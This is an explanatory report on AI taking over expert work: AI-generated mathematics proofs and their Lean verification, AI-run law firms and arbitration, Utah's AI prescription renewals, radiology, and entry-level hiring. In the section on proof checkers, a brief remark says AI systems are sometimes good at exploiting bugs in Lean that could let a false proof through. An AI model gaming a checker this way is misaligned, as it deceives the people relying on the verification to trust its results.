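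Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said one of the proofs would be "an instant Fields Medal" if a human had done it (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). The Fields Medal is among the highest honours in mathematics.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

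### Posing the problems

Somebody has to pose an open problem, find a method, complete the proof and judge whether the result matters. People posed the problems, often long ago. For example, one of the 722 papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960.

It is harder to tell how much expertise the prompts added, because OpenAI published them for only ten results. Scientific American described the prompt behind an earlier OpenAI proof as containing "quirky tricks" that engineers have discovered for coaxing a chatbot. Using such tricks takes skill with AI, which an engineer can have without knowing the mathematical field.

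Most of the mathematical expertise in a short prompt is in the problem itself. The question about fractions is whether a procedure exists that can take any equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication and always correctly determine whether it has a solution in fractions. A student could copy this from a textbook without knowing how to begin solving it, but mathematicians took most of the twentieth century to arrive at a question that is precise, hard and worth answering.

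The claim that experts must frame the problem holds here, but it does little to protect anyone's job. Experts framed these problems once, in public, and OpenAI could then use that framing 4,000 times. The person who typed the prompt didn't need to be one of those experts. The clinicians who shaped AMIE's interviews also supplied expertise that could be reused, but the mathematicians did so without knowing that an AI system would ever read their work.

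The mathematician Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the 4,000 problems. If its staff picked problems that looked within reach, the 9% success rate is weaker evidence of how AI would do on open problems in general. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, which shows how much the rate can depend on the choice of problems or the effort spent on each.

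### Finding the method

In August OpenAI had released a smaller batch of results, described in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments for roughly $2,000 in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also translated each argument into a form that a computer could check. By OpenAI's account, people did some of the writing but did not find the methods or carry out the proofs.

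The AI proofs often relied on methods developed by people, though. According to Scientific American, the earlier proof combined methods people had already tried and took them slightly further. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suspects that a reputation for difficulty keeps people away from some problems, so AI will keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard ones. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be less related. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics.

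The model did more than copy. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and remarked that human mathematicians also have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Much of what people mean by insight is seeing that a trick from one subject solves a problem in another. The model was trained on the published work of nearly every field, more than any mathematician can read, and this probably helped it find such connections.

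### The Navier–Stokes dispute

One disagreement is about how much a human's method contributed to a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. A famous problem with a million-dollar prize is whether a smooth flow can ever "blow up", meaning that the equations predict infinite speed at some point. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 agents had found the proof in 88 hours, so OpenAI spent far more on it than on a typical October result.

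Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

If Buckmaster is right, the agents started out knowing where to look, which was the most valuable information they could have had. A problem that has resisted specialists for decades has many plausible approaches, and 10,000 agents could spend 88 hours on the wrong one. Even a rumour that somebody had nearly solved it would make the search easier. If OpenAI is right, the agents independently arrived at a method that leading specialists were pursuing at the same time. That would be strong evidence against the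 idea that choosing an approach takes an experienced person. The instructions the agents received at the start of the run would probably do the most to show which account is right.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete, and each would benefit from having solved the problem first. Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI, so this is not a contest between a person and a machine. On 20 November they released a proof of blowup with no outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, covered the results on his blog that month. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

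This later result went further than the proof OpenAI had published in September. It looks more like the partnership that the professional firms described, in which specialists steer and AI does much of the work. But one case can't show that the steering was necessary, and nobody has reported what happens when a large group of agents works on the unforced problem without it.

### Elliptic curves

In November, Quanta Magazine published an article on the race to find high-ranking elliptic curves, which its headline presented as showing AI's current limits. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The line that just touches the curve at that point meets it again at *x* = 1.29, *y* = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions. Further lines give infinitely many more solutions.

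Every solution in fractions to this equation comes from that one starting point, so the curve has rank 1. Other curves need several independent starting points, and the rank is that number. Nobody knows whether there is a limit to how large a rank can be.

Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank for an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. This is real progress, because the record had risen slowly for decades. But the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and they did not settle whether ranks have an upper limit.

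The case is useful because checking was not the obstacle. A computer can easily confirm that every point in a list lies on a curve and that none can be made from the others. If AI needed only quick, certain checking, high-rank curves should have been easy for it to find.

### What a proof checker takes over

In mathematics, software now does part of the work that the checking claim reserves for experts. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can verify them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains that its main attraction is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that has already been verified. A check goes roughly as follows:

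1. A person or an AI system writes the statement of the theorem in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib or adding new ones.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof.
3. Lean's core program goes through the proof and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic.
4. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

Step 3 should catch the kind of sign error that led to the withdrawal of the three papers, none of which came with Lean code. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), written for Tao's blog, describes a Lean proof as exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics. Reading a long proof used to take specialists months or years. Taylor says anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now have their own papers verified.

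People are still needed for step 1. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. It is easy to write this in Lean for "natural numbers" and forget that Lean includes zero among them. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, because Lean can't check whether it is the theorem the writer intended.

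That example would be caught because Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The code for Lech's conjecture proves an impressive corollary but leaves out the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" would be misled.

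How much an expert has to read depends on the theorem. The code for the zeta-function result states it in nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error. By contrast, the AI company Axiom produced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement of that theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

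An expert still has to read about 2% of the code to check whether its terms mean what mathematicians mean by them. This task is different from reading the proof and much smaller.

The proof checker Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through, and AI systems are sometimes good at exploiting such bugs. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the code until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. In November he stressed that many of the October papers had not yet been through the tests he recommends, although he knew of no reason to expect them to fail.

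### Judging what matters

Mathematicians, not OpenAI's model, had decided that the zeta function was important, and they spent October arguing about what the new results were worth. AI also has a small part in these judgments. Leech and colleagues measure the release partly against a list of the 500 most important open problems, of which it solved 90, and that list reflects the judgment of AI systems.

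The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 would find new uses for them, some of them practical. He therefore wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are content to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. Nicholas Williams adds in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians first have to work out what the good conjectures should be. The October release didn't test this, because the model was given its conjectures. SnyderBench gives some reason to think this is a real gap in AI's abilities, because models' questions there lagged behind their research designs.

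Many mathematicians nevertheless feel that the work they trained for has changed. Williams writes that the era in which solving problems set mathematicians apart is ending. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes a "complicated mix of feelings" about the August batch, which included progress on a problem that Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. Wilton calls open problems a resource that the mathematical community built up over decades or centuries, and says they gave it goals and a way to measure progress. Wilton accuses OpenAI of washing that resource away for money. Henry Bradford worries that bright young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

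Others are more hopeful. Tao expects what he calls "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines divide up complex tasks, with people doing the creative parts and AI most of the technical work (IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Willison 2026). Buzzard wrote in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) that he was extremely excited, while many of his colleagues seemed to be in one of the first four stages of grief. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues welcome large-scale formalisation in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), but fear that rushing it would cause lasting damage.

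Tao's division of labour resembles the 20-60-20 rule and has the same difficulty. Sauer, who had just watched a model do something he considered creative, concludes that mathematicians should rethink what they do. Retreating to whatever still looks human this year, he argues, would leave them with a shrinking role.

### Why other professions may be different

In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), listed obstacles to AI doing high-quality mathematical research on its own, including long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought the same obstacles kept AI from doing many other jobs. He warned against reading too much into recent progress, but allowed that some of the obstacles might soon be overcome. By June 2026, four months before the 372, the best model was getting six or seven out of ten research-level problems basically right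 (Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

If the obstacles really are shared, lawyers and accountants should expect something similar, but there are reasons to doubt it. A mathematical problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the claim about context barely applies. The software contract, by contrast, did not include the decisive fact about the March deadline. A computer also cannot test "Is this contract safe to sign?" because the question has no formal statement.

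Software that rejects bad proofs also saves experts from reviewing failed attempts, which then use only computing time. OpenAI's model succeeded on 9% of its problems, and in GDPval an expert who reviewed all the AI's work lost time whenever the success rate was below about 28%. A law firm with 4,000 plausible memos, nine in ten of them wrong, would need lawyers to read them all.

However, more than half of the October papers had no Lean code, and OpenAI had withdrawn only three by the time the first reviews came out. Specialists had hardly begun reading the papers, so the number of errors was probably higher. Still, the model evidently reasons well without a machine checking the final text, which could be useful in legal arguments.

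The best evidence on whether this ability carries over to other professional work comes from the same family of models. A version of Astra found the ten August results, yet Epoch AI would not have accepted any of the work that the released GPT-6 Astra did on its staff's tasks. The two versions may differ, but a system can apparently solve problems that specialists could not and still fail to detect that it has set its own token limit too low.

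Mistakes in mathematics also do less harm. OpenAI withdrew its three papers within a day, and they had not led to any patient being treated or any client signing anything. Wilton objects that the company named no authors for the papers, which violates the customs of mathematics. In medicine or law, omitting the names could also be illegal.

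## Licences, liability and AI that acts without a professional

The responsibility claim is that a person must answer for professional work. It rests on the fact that a court can fine a lawyer who files a faulty brief, while a company that withdraws a faulty mathematics paper pays no fine. Accuracy scores cannot test this claim, so the evidence has to come from courts that have punished professionals for AI's mistakes and from authorities that have let AI do professional work.

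### Lawyers who filed invented cases

According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct over a brief citing legal authorities that an AI system had made up. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who knows the court and works there alongside an outside team. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge did not fine him.

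Lawyers are responsible for checking what they file in court, including anything a chatbot or trainee produced. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs or files a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. Conduct rules also require lawyers to work competently and be honest with the court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 case over invented citations, the judge accepted that lawyers may use AI but held that they must ensure their filings are accurate.

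Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of decisions about such material. The list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill. It grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that.

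Some people on the list represented themselves, so these are not all cases of careless lawyers. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many briefs lawyers now write with AI, so the list cannot show how often AI-aided briefs contain invented material.

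Some penalties are much heavier than the Delaware fines. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Such sanctions can deny the client a decision on the merits of the case, even though the lawyer made the mistake.

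The rulings show that courts hold a person responsible. They are much weaker evidence that the work needs a lawyer's judgment, because anyone with a legal database can check in a few minutes whether a case exists. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument is harder and takes training. But the fined lawyers had that training and still cited invented cases, much as most experts in the data-science hiring test missed the flaw in their own notebooks.

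### Garfield Law

In England and Wales, the regulator decided in advance who would be responsible for an AI system's mistakes. In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law as the first law firm to provide its services purely through AI. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 and that other law firms can offer the service under their own names. The AI guides clients through the small claims process as far as the trial.

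Garfield's AI takes a step only when the client has approved it. A plumber with an unpaid £1,800 invoice can confirm that the work was finished and that nobody paid, but probably would not notice if the claim named the wrong company as the debtor. The plumber's approval gives the AI context and permission, but the firm has to do the legal check. The SRA says that Garfield has supervision and monitoring in place, with closer oversight during the launch. The system also cannot propose case law, which avoids the problem of invented citations.

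Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry a minimum level of insurance. If the AI sued the wrong company and the plumber lost the £1,800, the plumber could presumably claim against the firm, as they could if a trainee had made the mistake.

The SRA has since authorised another firm, LawFairy, in the same way as any other law firm (International Bar Association, *UK's SRA takes unprecedented approach in authorising AI-enabled law firms*). Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, called Garfield's approval a significant milestone and stressed that solicitors are still accountable (Law Society of Ireland, *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law*, 2025). The SRA promised to monitor the new model closely but does not seem to have published any results. The most useful figure would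 be how often a solicitor has to correct the AI. If corrections are rare, the firm's solicitors remain accountable for the work, but it needs very little of their judgment.

### The AI arbitrator

An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties to a dispute agree to use instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). In a typical case, a builder might claim $60,000 for extra work that the owner denies having ordered.

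1. Both parties opt in. Dominic Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that neither can impose the AI on the other.
2. The AI reads their submissions, identifies the issues and summarises the case, as Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, describes.
3. It drafts an award, which is the arbitrator's decision with reasons.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues it.

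The American Arbitration Association (2025) says in its fact sheet that the AI does not decide cases on its own. It puts the savings at 35% or more of the cost and 20 to 25% of the time. Those are the association's own figures, but they are believable for a system in which someone still has to read the case.

If the award is wrong, the party that should have won usually bears the loss. The human arbitrator takes responsibility for the decision, but American law generally protects arbitrators from lawsuits over their mistakes. Courts can set an award aside for fraud or bias, but usually not because the arbitrator misread the contract. Businesses accepted these rules long before AI because they wanted a quick and final decision.

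Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), an article written partly by AI, reported in March that the system had processed its first official case. Even if that is right, one case is too little evidence to judge the quality of the awards or how often the human arbitrators change the drafts.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further. A 2024 state law allows its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend specific rules temporarily so that companies can test AI. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health-technology company, that lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A renewal works as follows:

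1. The patient learns that they are dealing with AI, proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine.
2. The system looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a prescription database. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had.
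4. It applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor licensed in Utah.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can ask a doctor to review it.

The AI cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled drugs such as opioids. But the original list of more than 170 permitted medicines included blood thinners, antidepressants and a drug for irregular heartbeats, along with vitamin D.

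In September 2026 Nolla Health launched a similar pilot in Utah, in which its AI issues *first* prescriptions for acne creams. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the three phases over which the doctor's role shrinks.

| What a doctor does | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (acne creams) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | 100 patients |
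| Reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients |
| Reviews only a sample | All later patients, 5–10% of renewals each month | All later patients, a sample each week |

From the second phase on, the AI acts before any doctor has looked at the case. The responsibility claim would fail if a regulator licensed AI to act without a professional. This permission comes close to that, but it is temporary and the state can withdraw it at any time.

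### Who answers for a Doctronic renewal

The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, and the company must cover any claims against the state offices. But the licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor who has no contact with the patient and is only the "named prescriber" when software made the renewal decision. In Delaware, by contrast, the judge found that local counsel had broken the conduct rules even though he received the brief at the last minute.

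The company's contract with patients restores some of that responsibility. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* counts each renewal as the named doctor's practice of medicine, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". The terms also establish a doctor-patient relationship, which should help a patient who sues for malpractice. Doctronic limits its liability for its general chatbot to $200 or what the user paid in the past six months, whichever is greater. For renewals, the limit is the amount of its insurance. Patients also agree to take most disputes to individual arbitration instead of court, unless they opt out within 30 days.

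### What has happened in Utah since

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the program's immediate suspension. They said the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State officials refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

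The board is right that a refill should involve a reassessment, but Doctronic claims in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI may ask patients more questions than their own doctor's office would. The board's members and the company both have a stake in the answer, so a comparison with ordinary refills would be better evidence than either side's description.

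Early results are reassuring but limited. After about three months, while the pilot was still in its first phase, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no strong evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This shows that the AI behaves much like a doctor in these cases, but not that its patients do as well as a doctor's patients.

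Doctors' organisations still oppose renewals without a doctor's review. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is "about judgment, context, and accountability". In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physicians' oversight.

Federal law may prove a bigger obstacle. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. A change in federal policy could therefore end the pilots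 even if they are working well.

### Whether a company can take the professional's place

Utah's agreement supports the argument that responsibility is a social rule and not a limit on what AI can do. Being responsible for work means explaining it, compensating people it harms and being punished for negligence. Doctronic promised to log every decision its AI makes, its insurance can pay patients, and the state can shut the service down. None of this requires a person to have considered the individual case. Legislators could make such an arrangement permanent, as they have made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products.

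There is also a case for shifting some responsibility to manufacturers even when a professional is involved. Brookings published an argument that surgeons should not bear all the blame when a robotic device fails to do what its maker promised, because makers would have little reason to improve the device if surgeons did. Traditionalists reply that surgeons can press makers to fix their products, but that is harder when a few large companies dominate the market.

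Utah officials are considering going further, and one long-term model in their slides is a licence for AI that resembles a doctor's. The Food and Drug Administration would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle continuing enforcement. But another set of slides, the State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, lists supervision, liability and the standard of care as unsettled.

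Insurance can replace a professional's personal liability only if the AI makes few enough mistakes. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If one renewal in 100,000 led to a claim and the average claim cost $100,000, claims would cost $1 per renewal, which the fee could cover. At one claim in 25,000 renewals, claims would use up the entire fee, and at one in 10,000 they would cost $10 per renewal. Responsibility is a social rule, but the price of transferring it depends on how often the AI is wrong.

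An AI system may also repeat the same mistake with many patients. A doctor who misunderstands a drug interaction puts their own patients at risk, but a fault in Doctronic's software could affect all its patients taking the drug. Hundreds of them might then have to share the same insurance limit. Regulators can respond by requiring more cover or a compensation fund, which would raise the price.

### Clients who want a person

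The partners in the 11 professional firms said that clients pay partly for somebody accountable, and they mean more than somebody who can pay compensation. A client can ask a lawyer why the advice left out a risk, watch how the lawyer answers, and complain to a regulator that can end the lawyer's career. A company can pay for a bad renewal and carry on, perhaps without anyone there feeling responsible for the decision. The threat to their careers also gives professionals a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong.

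The three permissions suggest that this preference varies with what is at stake. All began with small or narrow matters, and in two cases many people would otherwise go without help. The SRA's chief executive at the time pointed to small businesses that struggle to get legal services, and all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Somebody who needs a $4 renewal of a blood-pressure drug may be glad to get it without a doctor's attention, but the same person might not accept a company's warranty for a cancer diagnosis or a criminal defence. No regulator has yet tried that, and people might change their minds if AI clearly did the work better.

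### A signature without a review

A professional who signs a document is supposed to have examined it. When AI produces documents faster than anyone can read them, the signature may mean only that someone has agreed to take the blame. In Doctronic's third phase, doctors will review 5 to 10% of prescription renewals each month. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and five of them are dangerous. The chance that doctors see none of the five is about 59% with a 10% sample and about 77% with a 5% sample. Patients on a 30-day supply may also have taken most of their tablets before a doctor reviews the renewal.

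Sampling is still useful because it can reveal a common fault before the fault harms many people. But it protects future patients better than the patient whose renewal was wrong, so it can't be the reason for having a named doctor.

Requiring a real review of every renewal would use up much of the time the AI saves. Emanuel and Khosla's argument in *JAMA* also implies that doctors who overrule a good enough system will sometimes make its decisions worse. Nobody has tested whether this happens with prescription renewals. The first phase of the Utah pilot could provide some evidence if the state tracked what happened to patients whenever the doctor and the AI disagreed.

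A professional's signature on work they haven't read still gives an injured patient or client somebody with insurance to claim against, but it can't prevent the injury. The Delaware fines may make other lawyers more careful, because a lawyer can look up every case before filing a brief. But a doctor whose name goes on thousands of renewals won't be shown most of them, and so can't check them.

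## Radiologists, junior staff and programmers

If AI can take over work that depends on judgment, employers should eventually need fewer of the people who do it. The best-known forecast of this was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years.

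Ten years later there are too few radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists says the UK is short of 2,300 consultants (senior specialists). In 2025 the country spent a record £362 million on overtime, temporary doctors and private companies that read scans, enough to pay the salaries of more than 3,000 consultants. The American College of Radiology says the number of radiologists in the United States has grown, and the company Marit Health puts their average pay at $678,000 a year.

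Few medical students now seem to be staying away from radiology. In 2026 American hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). The number of places therefore probably limits the supply of radiologists more than students' fear of AI does. Marit Health argues that the forecast caused the shortage, because medical students believed it and stopped applying, and that may once have been true.

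### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Hinton's forecast about the technology was better than his advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists with an algorithm, published in 2019, that estimates from a chest X-ray how likely the patient is to have each of 14 common conditions. The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

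But the algorithm cannot detect conditions that are not on its list or read any other kind of scan. By 2020, 55 companies were selling 119 AI products for radiology, most of them meant to support a radiologist rather than work alone. A hospital that wanted to replace a radiologist would need tools for nearly everything that person might see in a year. It would also need someone to advise other doctors on which scan to order, explain unclear results and take tissue samples using a scan to guide the needle.

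Rules and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration do not usually make clinical decisions on their own. If a hospital let one do so, the hospital, the manufacturer or their insurers would have to pay the claims over missed tumours that a radiologist's insurance covers now.

Hospitals also order more scans than they used to. A hospital with 1,000 scans to read each day needs ten radiologists if each can read 100. If AI lets each radiologist read 125, the hospital needs only eight, but if the number of scans also rises to 1,250, it needs ten again. In practice, AI has not saved much time. Marit Health says AI has not delivered the promised productivity gains, and the radiologists tested by Agarwal and colleagues took 4% longer when they could see the AI's predictions.

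### What radiologists did with the AI's predictions

The experiment involved 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Along with each X-ray, they saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers compared their estimates with the average view of five experienced chest specialists.

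The clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' view. The history helps because many things look alike on an X-ray. For example, a pale patch in the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, even though most of the radiologists were less accurate than the AI. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. They also reduced it when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was there and was usually right.

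Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists revised their estimates:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × radiologist's own log-odds

Log-odds are a way of writing probabilities that lets us add up separate pieces of evidence. An ideal reasoner would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and would count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own evidence. The radiologists' *b* was smaller than their *d*, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had looked at.

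To see why the second mistake matters, suppose half the patients in a group have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and estimates a 75% chance that a patient has the condition, which is odds of 3 to 1. The AI also estimates 75%. If the two estimates are based on unrelated evidence, the combined odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds no information and the probability is still 75%.

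The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its prediction and the radiologist's view would have been more accurate than 86%. So the radiologists knew useful things that the AI did not, which supports the context claim. But they combined the two so badly that Agarwal and colleagues would give most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer. This weakens the checking claim, much as the trials in which doctors using a language model did worse than the model alone do. Better training might help, because the radiologists' mistakes followed a pattern.

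The algorithm is old and used only the image. A newer system that also used the patient's notes would remove some of the radiologist's advantage. General-purpose models now accept images along with text, and Google's AMIE can use skin photographs and heart tracings. Those are much simpler than a CT scan with hundreds of slices, so AMIE's results are weak evidence of whether a general model could do a radiologist's reading.

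### Office jobs that nobody was hired for

Hospitals kept training radiologists, but employers in many other fields have hired fewer beginners. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if the number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. That estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

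In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The drop in those industries is fairly small. If the share was normally 20%, it would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

The Burning Glass Institute's subtitle for the report describes AI as "narrowing the first rung of office careers", but its researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing supports their caution. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Hardly any firm can have replaced staff with it by then, so something else must have started the decline, even if AI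 has since prolonged it.

Payroll records are better evidence because they let researchers compare workers within the same firm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American provider of payroll software. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers was stable. A relative fall of 16% could mean, for example, that jobs for young people shrank by 10% in exposed occupations and grew by 7% in others.

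The study accounted for changes that affected a whole firm, such as caution about hiring when interest rates are high. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI does the task itself rather than helping a person do it. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found a similar pattern among new graduates. For those most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

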